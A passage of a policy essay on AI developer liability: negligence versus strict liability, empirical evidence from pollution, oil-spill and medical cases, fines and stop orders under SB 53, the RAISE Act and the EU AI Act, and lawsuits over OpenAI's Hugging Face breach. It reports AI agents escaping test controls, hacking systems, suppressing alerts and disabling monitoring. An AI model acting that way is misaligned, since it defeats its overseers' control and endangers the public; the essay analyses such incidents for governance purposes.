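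Developers can't fully escape liability by all promising less. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, even though radios weren't yet standard on tugs. A court could likewise find the whole AI industry careless, though a victim would have more trouble proving it if no developer had ever promised more.

Ramakrishnan suggests extra penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after failing to use a specific precaution that a comparable developer used, if that precaution could plausibly have prevented it. One careful company could then raise the standard for its rivals, whatever they had promised. Developers would gain nothing by writing a vague framework, but they might be tempted to agree not to adopt expensive precautions.

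### Proving who caused the harm

Suppose a startup builds a hacking assistant on another company's model, and a criminal uses it to steal bank passwords. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. A victim who does trace the theft to the model and sues for negligence must also show that the theft would not have happened if the model's developer had been careful. If the developer skipped a safety test, it can argue that the test would have missed the problem, or that the criminal would have used another model.

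Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax these requirements when applying them would leave a whole class of deserving victims without compensation, as they did for people with cancers caused by asbestos. In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. The same reasoning would help a victim whose attacker had used a model released without the usual protections.

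Judges tend to be more lenient about causation when a defendant has clearly been careless. Ramakrishnan speculates that they might dismiss more cases under strict liability, where victims wouldn't need to present evidence of carelessness. But strict liability would spare victims from proving what a skipped test would have found. It therefore helps most when both sides agree that the model caused the harm but dispute what the developer should have done.

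Ball worries that lawyers will sue whoever has the most money. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built with models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. An American victim would find Anthropic the easiest to sue, even if the startup was mostly to blame. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislation could clarify how to divide the damages. If each company owed only its own share, Anthropic would have less to fear, but the victim might have trouble collecting the rest from a startup abroad.

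### Slow lawsuits and inexpert juries

A tort case can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and the model may be obsolete by then. Most cases settle without a ruling that could guide other developers. If a catastrophe is bad enough, there may be nobody left to sue, or no solvent company to pay damages.

The delay matters less than it seems for ordinary harm, because a company can anticipate a lawsuit, and years of legal costs and embarrassing disclosures are themselves a deterrent. The objection is much stronger for catastrophes. The damages Weil proposes for near misses would make developers pay some of the cost earlier, but only if near misses happen before a catastrophe.

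A long wait for a verdict can even make a developer more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a company that has already caused more damage than it can pay for. While it waits, it may rush out a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive. If the gamble fails, the company loses little more than it would have lost anyway.

How much liability deters a developer also depends on the developer's own estimate of the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the companies keenest to release models may be the ones that most underestimate the risks, rather than the ones with the safest models. Motivated reasoning would make this worse. Larger damages won't deter a company that believes it will never have to pay them.

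If a case reaches trial, people with no training in AI would have to judge practices that experts still dispute. Ball fears that a random jury in an unusual case could set the first real safety standard for the industry, and that a single bad ruling could delay American developers by months.

Juries already decide technical cases about drugs and aircraft with the help of expert witnesses. Independent experts may be harder to find in AI, because many people who test models used to work for the developers. Some probably still own shares in those companies, and testing groups depend on developers for access to the models. Ramakrishnan's rule for obvious malfunctions would let a victim reach the jury without an expert.

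### Open weights and small firms

Ball argues that any liability rule would amount to strict liability for developers that publish their weights. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't watch how people use it. A victim's lawyer could always argue that keeping the model on the company's own servers would have been safer.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence can account for this, because a court can weigh the danger of an open release against its benefits. For example, security teams could use a published model to defend their systems, and outside researchers could study it. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the attacks without getting credit for those it helped prevent. Open models are also harder to trace, so their developers might escape many claims under either rule.

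Legal costs are harder for small firms to bear. A $5 million legal defense would use up half the annual revenue of a company earning $10 million a year, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. Insurance may not help. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, businesses from vaccine makers to day-care providers struggled to get liability cover. But small firms are also more likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. The same liability rule could therefore deter a startup from selling a useful medical chatbot without deterring it from taking a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster.

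Lawmakers could use a compute threshold to exempt small firms, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill does. But a fixed threshold would cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, and it would miss small, dangerous models.

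## Evidence on whether liability changes conduct

Supporters and critics of liability both assume that companies behave differently when they may have to pay for harm later. Economists have tested this on factories, oil companies and doctors, but nobody has tested it properly on AI developers. Most of the tests use cases where a court or legislature changed the liability rules for some of them but not others.

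### When parent companies gained protection

Under the Superfund law of 1980, the US government can make a company pay to clean up land it has polluted, however careful the company was and even if the site has closed. The average clean-up costs $43 million. Many of the plants belong to subsidiaries, separate companies owned by a parent. If a subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent may or may not have to pay the rest of the clean-up bill.

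Until 1998, a parent company's liability for a subsidiary's pollution depended on where the plant was. In some regions, federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. In others, the parent usually paid only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance through fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in United States v. Bestfoods, though a parent that ran the polluting plant itself would still be liable. The ruling therefore gave parents new protection only in the regions that had used the broader tests.

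*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares toxic emissions from the two groups of plants between 1994 and 2003, using data on 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. The comparisons are among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals, so the result shouldn't depend on one company's fortunes or on changes in the use of one chemical.

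The comparison suggests that, in the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than they otherwise would have. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17%. Emissions didn't rise at plants without a parent company, as one would expect if the ruling caused the increase.

The plants took 15–17% fewer measures to prevent pollution, such as modifying equipment. They didn't produce more or hire more people. Most of the extra pollution came from subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, and from parent companies that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities.

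This is unusually direct evidence of the judgment-proof problem, because the ruling mainly changed who pays once a subsidiary runs out of money. Companies put less effort into prevention even though solvent subsidiaries still had to pay for their own clean-ups and separate hazardous waste rules stayed in force.

The exact percentages are less certain. Plants report their own emissions, although an official audit came within 3% of their figures in most industries. Nearly 85% of the records show no ground emissions at all, which makes an average percentage change hard to interpret. The study also compares only eleven court regions, so an unrelated regional event could have distorted the result, but Akey and Appel left out each region in turn and still found an increase.

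Investors also seem to have thought the ruling mattered. After the Supreme Court heard the arguments, shares in the companies with the most to gain rose by about 1% relative to the others. They didn't move when the Court announced its decision, probably because investors had already guessed the result.

### Strict liability and chemical spills

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree over the choice between strict liability and negligence, which Bestfoods didn't change. American states have made that choice in their own clean-up laws, which cover sites outside the federal programme. Twenty-seven states had strict liability in 1987 and forty by 1995, while the rest used negligence.

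Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, counted the people injured by chemical spills in each state over those years. States with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states with negligence rules. Allowing for permanent differences between states shrank the gap to about 40%.

States tended to adopt strict liability after they had already had many spills and injuries, so this result doesn't show that strict liability makes spills worse. To account for this, Alberini and Austin predicted each state's law from characteristics such as its past spills, its industries and its residents' education, and used the prediction in place of the actual law. The result then reversed. They estimated that a state with strict liability would have about half as many injuries as a comparable state without it.

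This second result is reliable only if some of those characteristics affect injuries only through the law, but a state's past spills probably help predict its current ones whatever its law. Alberini and Austin also couldn't calculate the standard errors their method requires, so the estimate is probably less certain than it looks. When they examined only the states with strict liability, they found a much smaller improvement, with injuries falling by about 10% over five years. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* also concludes that strict liability reduces spills, but again only after allowing for states' reasons for adopting it.

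Researchers who study AI liability laws will probably face the same difficulty. If states adopt strict liability after serious AI incidents, a simple comparison between states could make the law look harmful even if it works.

### Hazardous work and small firms

Liability can also change who does the dangerous work. A large company can pay a small one to do it, and the small company can go bankrupt if something goes wrong.

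Alberini and Austin describe an extreme case. In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. Regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32, and it never paid. Superfund didn't exist in 1973, so it can't have caused the arrangement, but the case shows that a large fine can matter little to a small contractor.

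In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for the same pattern across the American economy. They focused on hazards that cause illness many years after exposure, because the delay gives companies time to move dangerous work elsewhere before anyone sues. Between 1967 and 1980, as liability for such illnesses grew, small companies tended to enter the industries where the risk of that liability was highest. Ringleb and Wiggins suspected that larger companies were splitting off hazardous work to protect their assets.

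But an increase in small firms doesn't prove that anyone is dodging liability, because they might have entered for another reason. *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton 1998) models an industry in which every firm can pay for the harm it causes. If doubling a plant's output quadruples the damage from an accident, for example, heavier liability makes it cheaper to run smaller plants. This leaves room for new firms, and those firms take as much care as they should.

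Alberini and Austin's data are more informative because they connect plant size with injuries. In states with strict liability, 1% more plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with about 1.2% more injuries, while the number of larger plants had no clear association with injuries. In states with negligence rules, 1% more large plants was associated with about 1.7% more injuries, while the number of small plants had no clear association. This fits the theory that strict liability pushed dangerous work into small firms, but the data don't identify who caused each spill. In the later version of the study, Alberini and Austin more cautiously suggest that small firms may have specialised in riskier work without necessarily growing in number.

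Texas made small oil and gas firms take liability more seriously with a 2001 law that required drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond what they could pay for themselves. Insurers set premiums partly according to each driller's safety record, according to an American Economic Association summary of the research. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small drillers' environmental records improved substantially and that they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. The rest was expensive production that may have cost society more than it was worth.

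This is good evidence for compulsory insurance, which Weil proposes for AI developers. It also complicates the objection that liability is unfair to small firms. Some small drillers lost business under the Texas law, but they may have been competitive only because others bore part of their costs.

### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

Oil spills resemble AI catastrophes more closely than most pollution does, because a few very large spills do much of the damage. In 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required tanker owners to have liability insurance of $10 million or $1,200 per gross ton, whichever was greater, and made their liability unlimited in cases of gross negligence. The Act also required tankers in American waters to have double hulls by 2015.

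Between 1973 and 1990, American waters had 18 tanker and barge spills of more than a million gallons each, according to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998). There were none from 1991 to 1995. At the earlier rate of one a year, the chance of five years without such a spill would have been less than 1%.

Double hulls can't explain the improvement, because owners had barely started replacing their old tankers. But the report could not establish how much of the improvement came from the Act's other provisions. International rules were also changing, the Coast Guard's records were inconsistent, and one or two very large spills could have changed the results dramatically.

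Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, used data from 1976 to 2004 to try to separate the causes of the decline in oil spills, which had begun well before the Act. They allowed for changes in the amount of oil shipped, the size and number of tankers, and the price of oil, since owners may be more careful with a valuable cargo. They still found fewer spills after the Act took effect, and fewer as double hulls became more common.

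Homan and Steiner attribute the first effect to greater liability. But they measured it by comparing the years before and after the Act, so it could also reflect better inspections, new emergency plans or the shock of the Exxon Valdez spill. They also estimated some quarterly figures from annual ones, which added data points without adding information.

Soon after Congress passed the Act, tanker owners looked for ways to shield themselves from liability, and industry officials warned that some of these could cause more spills, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*. One fear was that "rustbucket" tankers would take over the American trade. But the journal later reported, in *Decline Listed for Spills off the US*, that the average quality rating of tankers in American waters had risen slightly between early 1989 and early 1992. The insurance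 requirement may have helped, because an owner with few assets still had to find an insurer.

### What liability costs

Fear of lawsuits can also lead people to take precautions that aren't worth their cost. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied this in *Defensive Medicine*, using the American military's health system. Active-duty personnel can't sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but their families can, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. When military hospitals closed, some patients had to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health, which helped Frakes and Gruber isolate the effect of a possible lawsuit.

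"Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity" (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) estimates that spending on hospital care was about 5% lower when the patient couldn't sue, and finds no sign that these patients did worse. Doctors therefore seem to respond to liability, but partly by providing care that doesn't help patients. An AI developer might similarly run tests that would impress a jury without making a catastrophe any less likely.

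Liability can also hold back innovation by companies that haven't been sued. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) examines what happened after a maker of faulty jaw implants went bankrupt around 1990. Patients sued DuPont, a far richer company that had supplied one of the materials. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patents for new implants fell by about a third compared with those for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting didn't clearly change.

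This is close to Ball's worry that victims will sue whichever AI company has the most money. A developer that had to pay for its customers' mistakes might refuse to supply hospitals or security firms, and most of the lost innovation would then be at those hospitals and firms. But Galasso and Luo counted patents, so their study can't show how many of the missing implants would have been safe and useful.

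### Which findings apply to AI developers

The Bestfoods result is probably the most applicable to AI. It arises whenever a rich company controls a poorer one without having to pay its debts. A large technology company could put dangerous training runs in a subsidiary and keep most of its assets out of the victims' reach. A liability law for AI would deter this only if it also made the parent liable.

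The findings about small firms apply less well to training frontier models. A firm with a dozen employees can make pesticides, but it can't afford the billions of dollars needed to train such a model. Small firms are more likely to take over the risky uses of AI, such as running hacking agents on another company's model. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, the company that developed the AI would still be liable if this led to a catastrophe.

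The size of the effects won't carry over to AI developers. A factory produces waste every year, inspectors can test the soil, and managers can see what similar companies have paid. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes to learn from, so their response to liability will depend much more on their own opinion of the risk.

The possible damage is also much larger. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI, like nuclear power, could cause more harm than any industry could pay for. Even polluters sometimes owe more than they can pay. Akey and Appel note that under Superfund, the government claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of what it claimed.

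The studies are therefore a better guide to incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which has an identifiable victim and a cost a court could estimate. But preventing such incidents may not prevent a catastrophe, as Weil acknowledges, and oil spills show why. In the 15 years or so before the National Research Council's report, collisions and groundings accounted for about 70% of the oil spilled by tankers and barges. Between 1991 and 1995, when there were no very large spills, collisions and groundings accounted for only a small share of the oil spilled by tankers. A company that learned only from those years might have neglected the main cause of the worst accidents.

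### How insurers and AI companies have responded

Compulsory insurance also works only if insurers are willing to sell it. In 1983, at least a dozen insurers offered pollution cover in the United States, and more than 40 had formed a pool to spread the risk. By the end of 1984, the London companies that insured the insurers had withdrawn. Only about eight insurers worldwide still offered pollution cover, mostly for small sites such as petrol stations, and only two covered heavy risks such as chemical plants, according to *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance*, a Cato Institute article. If a law had required full cover then, many chemical plants would have struggled to operate legally.

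Some insurers are also trying to limit their exposure to AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. A month earlier, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had at most $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and one of its sources put the figure much lower. OpenAI defines severe economic damage as hundreds of billions of dollars or more, so $300 million would cover less than 1% of it.

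If an insurer excludes AI losses from a policy, the insured company bears them itself, which could make it more careful. But the insurer then has no reason to inspect a developer's tests or offer a discount for better safeguards. Kierans and colleagues hope that good documentation will help developers get cover, and cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers thought it could help nuclear operators get cover. Nobody has shown that documentation is having this effect for frontier AI companies.

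The clearest changes after lawsuits have been in consumer chatbots. In October 2025, a year after a mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, the company, which lets people talk to fictional characters, announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with them. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after a family sued it over a teenager's death. Both companies also faced pressure from regulators and the press, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. No public evidence shows that fear of a lawsuit has led a developer to test more thoroughly for a catastrophic capability or to declare a threshold crossed sooner.

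## Penalties, audits and stop orders tied to thresholds

Governments can act before a catastrophe by fining a developer for breaking its safety framework, suing it for misleading the public about its tests, or ordering it to stop using a model. The developer then has a reason to respect a threshold even if it never expects to pay for a disaster. These penalties also reduce the judgment-proof problem, because a fine only has to outweigh what the developer gains by breaking the rule, rather than cover a trillion dollars of harm.

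### Laws that enforce a developer's own rules

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. But each company decides which capabilities would create such a risk.

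Companies can also change their thresholds. If a change is significant, SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. In December 2025, xAI included its limit on dishonesty in the framework it published for this law. It removed the limit six months later.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law but has a higher fine for repeat violations. It also gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois passed a third law, SB 315, in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes all three as transparency laws. He writes that Anthropic supported this approach because detailed rules written too early might impose pointless work and miss the most important risks.

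The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. A company that signs the code's safety chapter sets its own risk tiers, but it must justify them to the European Commission's AI Office and usually let independent evaluators test its models. The Commission can also run its own tests and demand access to a model.

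| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the threshold? | The developer | The developer | The developer, within the code's requirements |
| Who checks it? | The developer, though the attorney general can investigate | The developer, with a new state office overseeing it | The developer, usually with independent evaluators, and the AI Office |
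| Can the developer rewrite it? | Yes, if it publishes its reasons | Yes, if it publishes its reasons | Yes, if it sends the AI Office the new version and its reasons |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

No regulator is known to have fined a developer under any of these laws, but the Commission gained its power to fine developers only in August 2026, and New York's law hasn't taken effect yet.

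SB 53 also has a gap for near misses. Developers must report losing control of a model if someone dies or is injured as a result. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has clearly increased. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it could depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely escaped from a badly built test.

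### How large a fine would have to be

In the earlier invented example, a developer with a model just over a shutdown threshold saved about $3.5 billion by testing weakly. If regulators had a 25% chance of finding out, the fine would have to exceed $14 billion to make weak testing unprofitable, since the expected fine would be a quarter of the full amount.

That fine is enormous, but a company worth hundreds of billions could pay it. The emissions scandal cost Volkswagen more than $20 billion. By comparison, strict liability deterred the developer in the previous example only if a court could take more than $800 billion from it.

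Existing fines are much too small. The table assumes a developer with $50 billion of annual turnover and the same 25% chance of detection.

| Fine | Amount | Largest saving it would deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $250,000 |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | $750,000 |
| EU maximum | $1.5 billion | $375 million |
| Fine needed in the example | $14 billion | $3.5 billion |

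A court might count one weakly tested model as several violations of SB 53, but the state would need 14,000 violations to reach $14 billion in penalties. If each day on the market counted as one violation, reaching that total would take about 38 years.

The EU's $1.5 billion fine wouldn't be enough in this example even if regulators always caught the developer, because the developer saved $3.5 billion. But a fine could work at thresholds with milder consequences. When crossing the threshold cost the developer only $200 million, weak testing saved it about $90 million. A $360 million fine, which the EU could impose, would remove that gain. So the EU's penalties may be large enough to stop a developer from avoiding routine safeguards, but probably not from avoiding a shutdown.

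The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic has proposed fines that are based on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. A $14 billion fine would be 28% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Legislators may find it easier to improve detection than to impose a fine that large. If the chance of catching the developer rose from 25% to 80%, the necessary fine would fall from $14 billion to about $4.4 billion.

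A regulator could also impose the shutdown that the developer avoided. This would cost the developer $8 billion in the roughly 79% of cases where its weak test had kept it under the threshold, so being caught would cost it $6.3 billion on average. If a shutdown were the only penalty, weak testing would still be profitable until the chance of detection reached about 56%. But adding a shutdown to a fine would cut the fine needed to deter weak testing, at a 25% chance of detection, from $14 billion to about $8 billion. Unlike a fine, a shutdown also stops people from using the dangerous model.

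Personal penalties for executives might influence decisions that a corporate fine wouldn't, because executives decide how to test models but shareholders pay most of a corporate fine. In June 2026, Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

Very large penalties also give a company that has already broken the rule more reason to hide the evidence, as they did at Volkswagen. Regulators could offset this by greatly reducing the penalty when a developer reports its own violation before anyone else discovers it.

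### When a voluntary rule becomes binding

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write weaker ones. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the new document significantly thinner because it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

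At the time, Anthropic's promise to stop work without adequate protections was only in its voluntary policy, not in the framework that California could enforce. The company therefore wouldn't have violated that framework by breaking the promise, or by dropping it, as it did less than two months after the law took effect.

Anthropic said the two documents have different purposes. The compliance framework covers what the law requires, and the voluntary policy sets out what the company considers best practice, including where that goes beyond the law. This explanation has some merit, because a company may want to try an ambitious safeguard without risking a fine if it proves unworkable, and Anthropic had revised its voluntary policy five times by July 2026.

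But this arrangement weakens one of Anthropic's arguments for the law. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic warned that competition could give companies growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes, and said the law would create a level playing field for disclosure. SB 53 does require a company to publish something, but the company can still put its strongest commitments in a document that the state can't enforce.

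The fine alone probably doesn't explain why Anthropic did this, since $1 million is trivial for a company of its size. The company may have worried more about bad publicity from a violation, or about giving victims evidence for a later lawsuit. OpenAI also has a separate compliance document.

SB 53 partly covers the voluntary policy, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. But it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption could protect staff whose motivated reasoning led them to a wrong but defensible conclusion, which is the kind of threshold gaming that is hardest to prove.

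Gallagher doubts that independent audits would solve the problem, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with a document designed to be easy to comply with. She thinks developers also need minimum standards that they don't write themselves. In the United States, a private nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes accounting rules, and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI. The government would choose the safety outcomes, and licensed private bodies would compete to find ways of achieving them.

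Ball, who proposed private certification for AI developers, has argued that SB 53 is better for lacking detailed requirements, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define good standards. That is a good reason to keep exact test scores out of a statute, but it gives less support for letting a company publish a threshold with no consequence for crossing it. Legislators could require every threshold to have a stated consequence and let experts decide where to set the threshold.

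### Lawsuits over misleading safety claims

A state may be able to use ordinary consumer protection law against a company that misdescribes its testing. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. Most of their allegations concern ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable users. But the states also accused OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also cited the hacking incidents and argued that the risk from rogue agents was foreseeable.

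California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is much more closely related to thresholds because it concerns how OpenAI tested dangerous models and what it told the public about those tests. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company assured people it ran tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping. He counts the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 known incidents.

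CBS News reports that California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Neither claim requires the state to show that Astra or any other model crossed a threshold. California also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast.

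OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the breach and to its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on either side's claims.

The federal government may bring similar cases. In September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency, which can act against deceptive business practices, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An investigation doesn't mean the agency has found a violation.

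Consumer protection suits can produce much larger penalties than SB 53 can. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, and a court may count violations by the number of people misled. At $10,000 each, 1.4 million violations would total $14 billion. Fortune reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August 2026 over its platforms' effects on children. The settlement shows that state lawsuits can produce payments as large as the fine that the example requires. But Meta's case involved a huge number of users and years of litigation, so states may not be able to get as much from a developer that ran one weak test.

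One weakness of misstatement suits as a way to enforce thresholds is that they punish misleading statements rather than the danger itself. A developer that honestly announced plans to release a very dangerous model wouldn't be misleading anyone. A developer could also protect itself by promising less or describing its tests more vaguely. Misstatement suits therefore work best alongside a law that requires companies to disclose specific facts.

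They can also discourage openness. California's complaint cites two of OpenAI's own publications as evidence. In one, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In the other, it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that their employers should publish less. But secrecy is also a legal risk, since California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

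### Orders to stop

The eight states that sued in October also want courts to restrict OpenAI's future work. One demand is that OpenAI not develop models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). A judge would probably find this hard to enforce, because there is no agreed way to prove that a model is aligned. Legislators could instead decide in advance when a government may stop a model and who has to prove the danger.

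The European Commission can already require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power for the US government. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argued that the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. By October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress, and Politico obtained a copy.

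The bill would require independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, to assess developers and their models regularly. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kind the bill covers would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, because neither it nor any other federal agency could do so independently, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

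The judge could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) notes that the 72 hours would start when the evaluator finishes its assessment, not when the danger first appears.

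Zvi Mowshowitz called this bar "absurdly high" and argued that the bill would leave people less safe than doing nothing, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). Nathan Calvin, Nat Purser and Nate Soares also warned that the bill would weaken existing protections. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording came directly from California law and that the bill wouldn't free companies from liability or stop the government from using its other tools. He conceded that it might be time to reconsider the thresholds.

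Cimino is right about where the numbers came from, but California's SB 53 uses them to help determine which risks a company has to plan for, while Anthropic's bill uses them to determine when the government can stop a model. A definition that works well for planning can be too demanding for an emergency power, especially when the danger must also be imminent.

The word "imminent" is probably a bigger problem than the number of victims, since fifty is low compared with the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The hypothetical model described earlier has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Its expected harm is $10 billion, ten times the bill's figure, yet a judge could reasonably decide that a 1% chance isn't an imminent risk.

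The bill also puts the burden of proof on the government. OpenAI began restricting Astra when it could not rule out Critical capability, but under the bill the Commerce Department would have to show a judge that a catastrophe was foreseeable and close. In Karnofsky's grey zone, where the evidence is unclear, the government would usually lose.

Stop orders should arguably be hard to get, because one could cost a company billions of dollars, and a government could use one to punish a political opponent or help a favoured competitor. Review by a judge is a sensible protection against such misuse. Legislators could keep that review but require less proof, for example by allowing a short suspension on weaker evidence while evaluators finish their tests.

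The bill would also override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Those are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In June, Anthropic's position was that state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposals (Quartz, 2026). The critics evidently don't think the draft meets that test. California's claims against OpenAI might survive because they rely on general nuisance and unfair competition laws, though that would depend on the bill's final wording.

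Baker Botts calls this an early draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress. President Trump opposes new AI rules, so any strong version is unlikely to become law soon.

### Who can establish that a model crossed the line

Fines, lawsuits and stop orders all require someone to find out what happened. Outsiders often can't even tell which model a company has released. In February 2026, Google updated a product called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test. Google said the product ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance.

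When The Midas Project asked about this, Google said its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said it had done further tests and found the product safe. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update. Gallagher thinks this suggests that Deep Think had already been running on a new, unannounced model. The public evidence isn't enough to confirm or rule this out, but an evaluator with access to Google's systems could probably have checked within minutes.

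Subpoenas come too late to provide this kind of check, because a regulator that learns about a weak test months after a model's release can punish the developer but not prevent the release. California served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, more than two months after the Hugging Face breach, and in mid-November the state was still complaining that it hadn't received the information it needed.

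Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a company. They could act sooner because they can see its tests and logs as staff produce them. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them in September 2026, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. METR, for example, has had staff embedded at Anthropic, and its investigation of the Hugging Face breach showed how much outsiders can learn from internal records. According to CyberScoop, nonprofits like METR have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them.

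The value of an embedded evaluator depends on what it can publish. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as a working attack or a customer's data, but a company that can veto the evaluator's conclusion can hide a crossed threshold. A better rule would let the company remove sensitive details but guarantee the evaluator's right to publish its conclusion and to say when the company has removed something important. The company also shouldn't be able to end the evaluator's access over a finding it dislikes.

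Anthropic's bill would let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That rule wouldn't have fixed the audits in Gujarat, where auditors had reason to fear that a factory would replace them if they reported too many violations. To remove that fear, the bill would need to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, or at least guarantee the evaluator several years of work.

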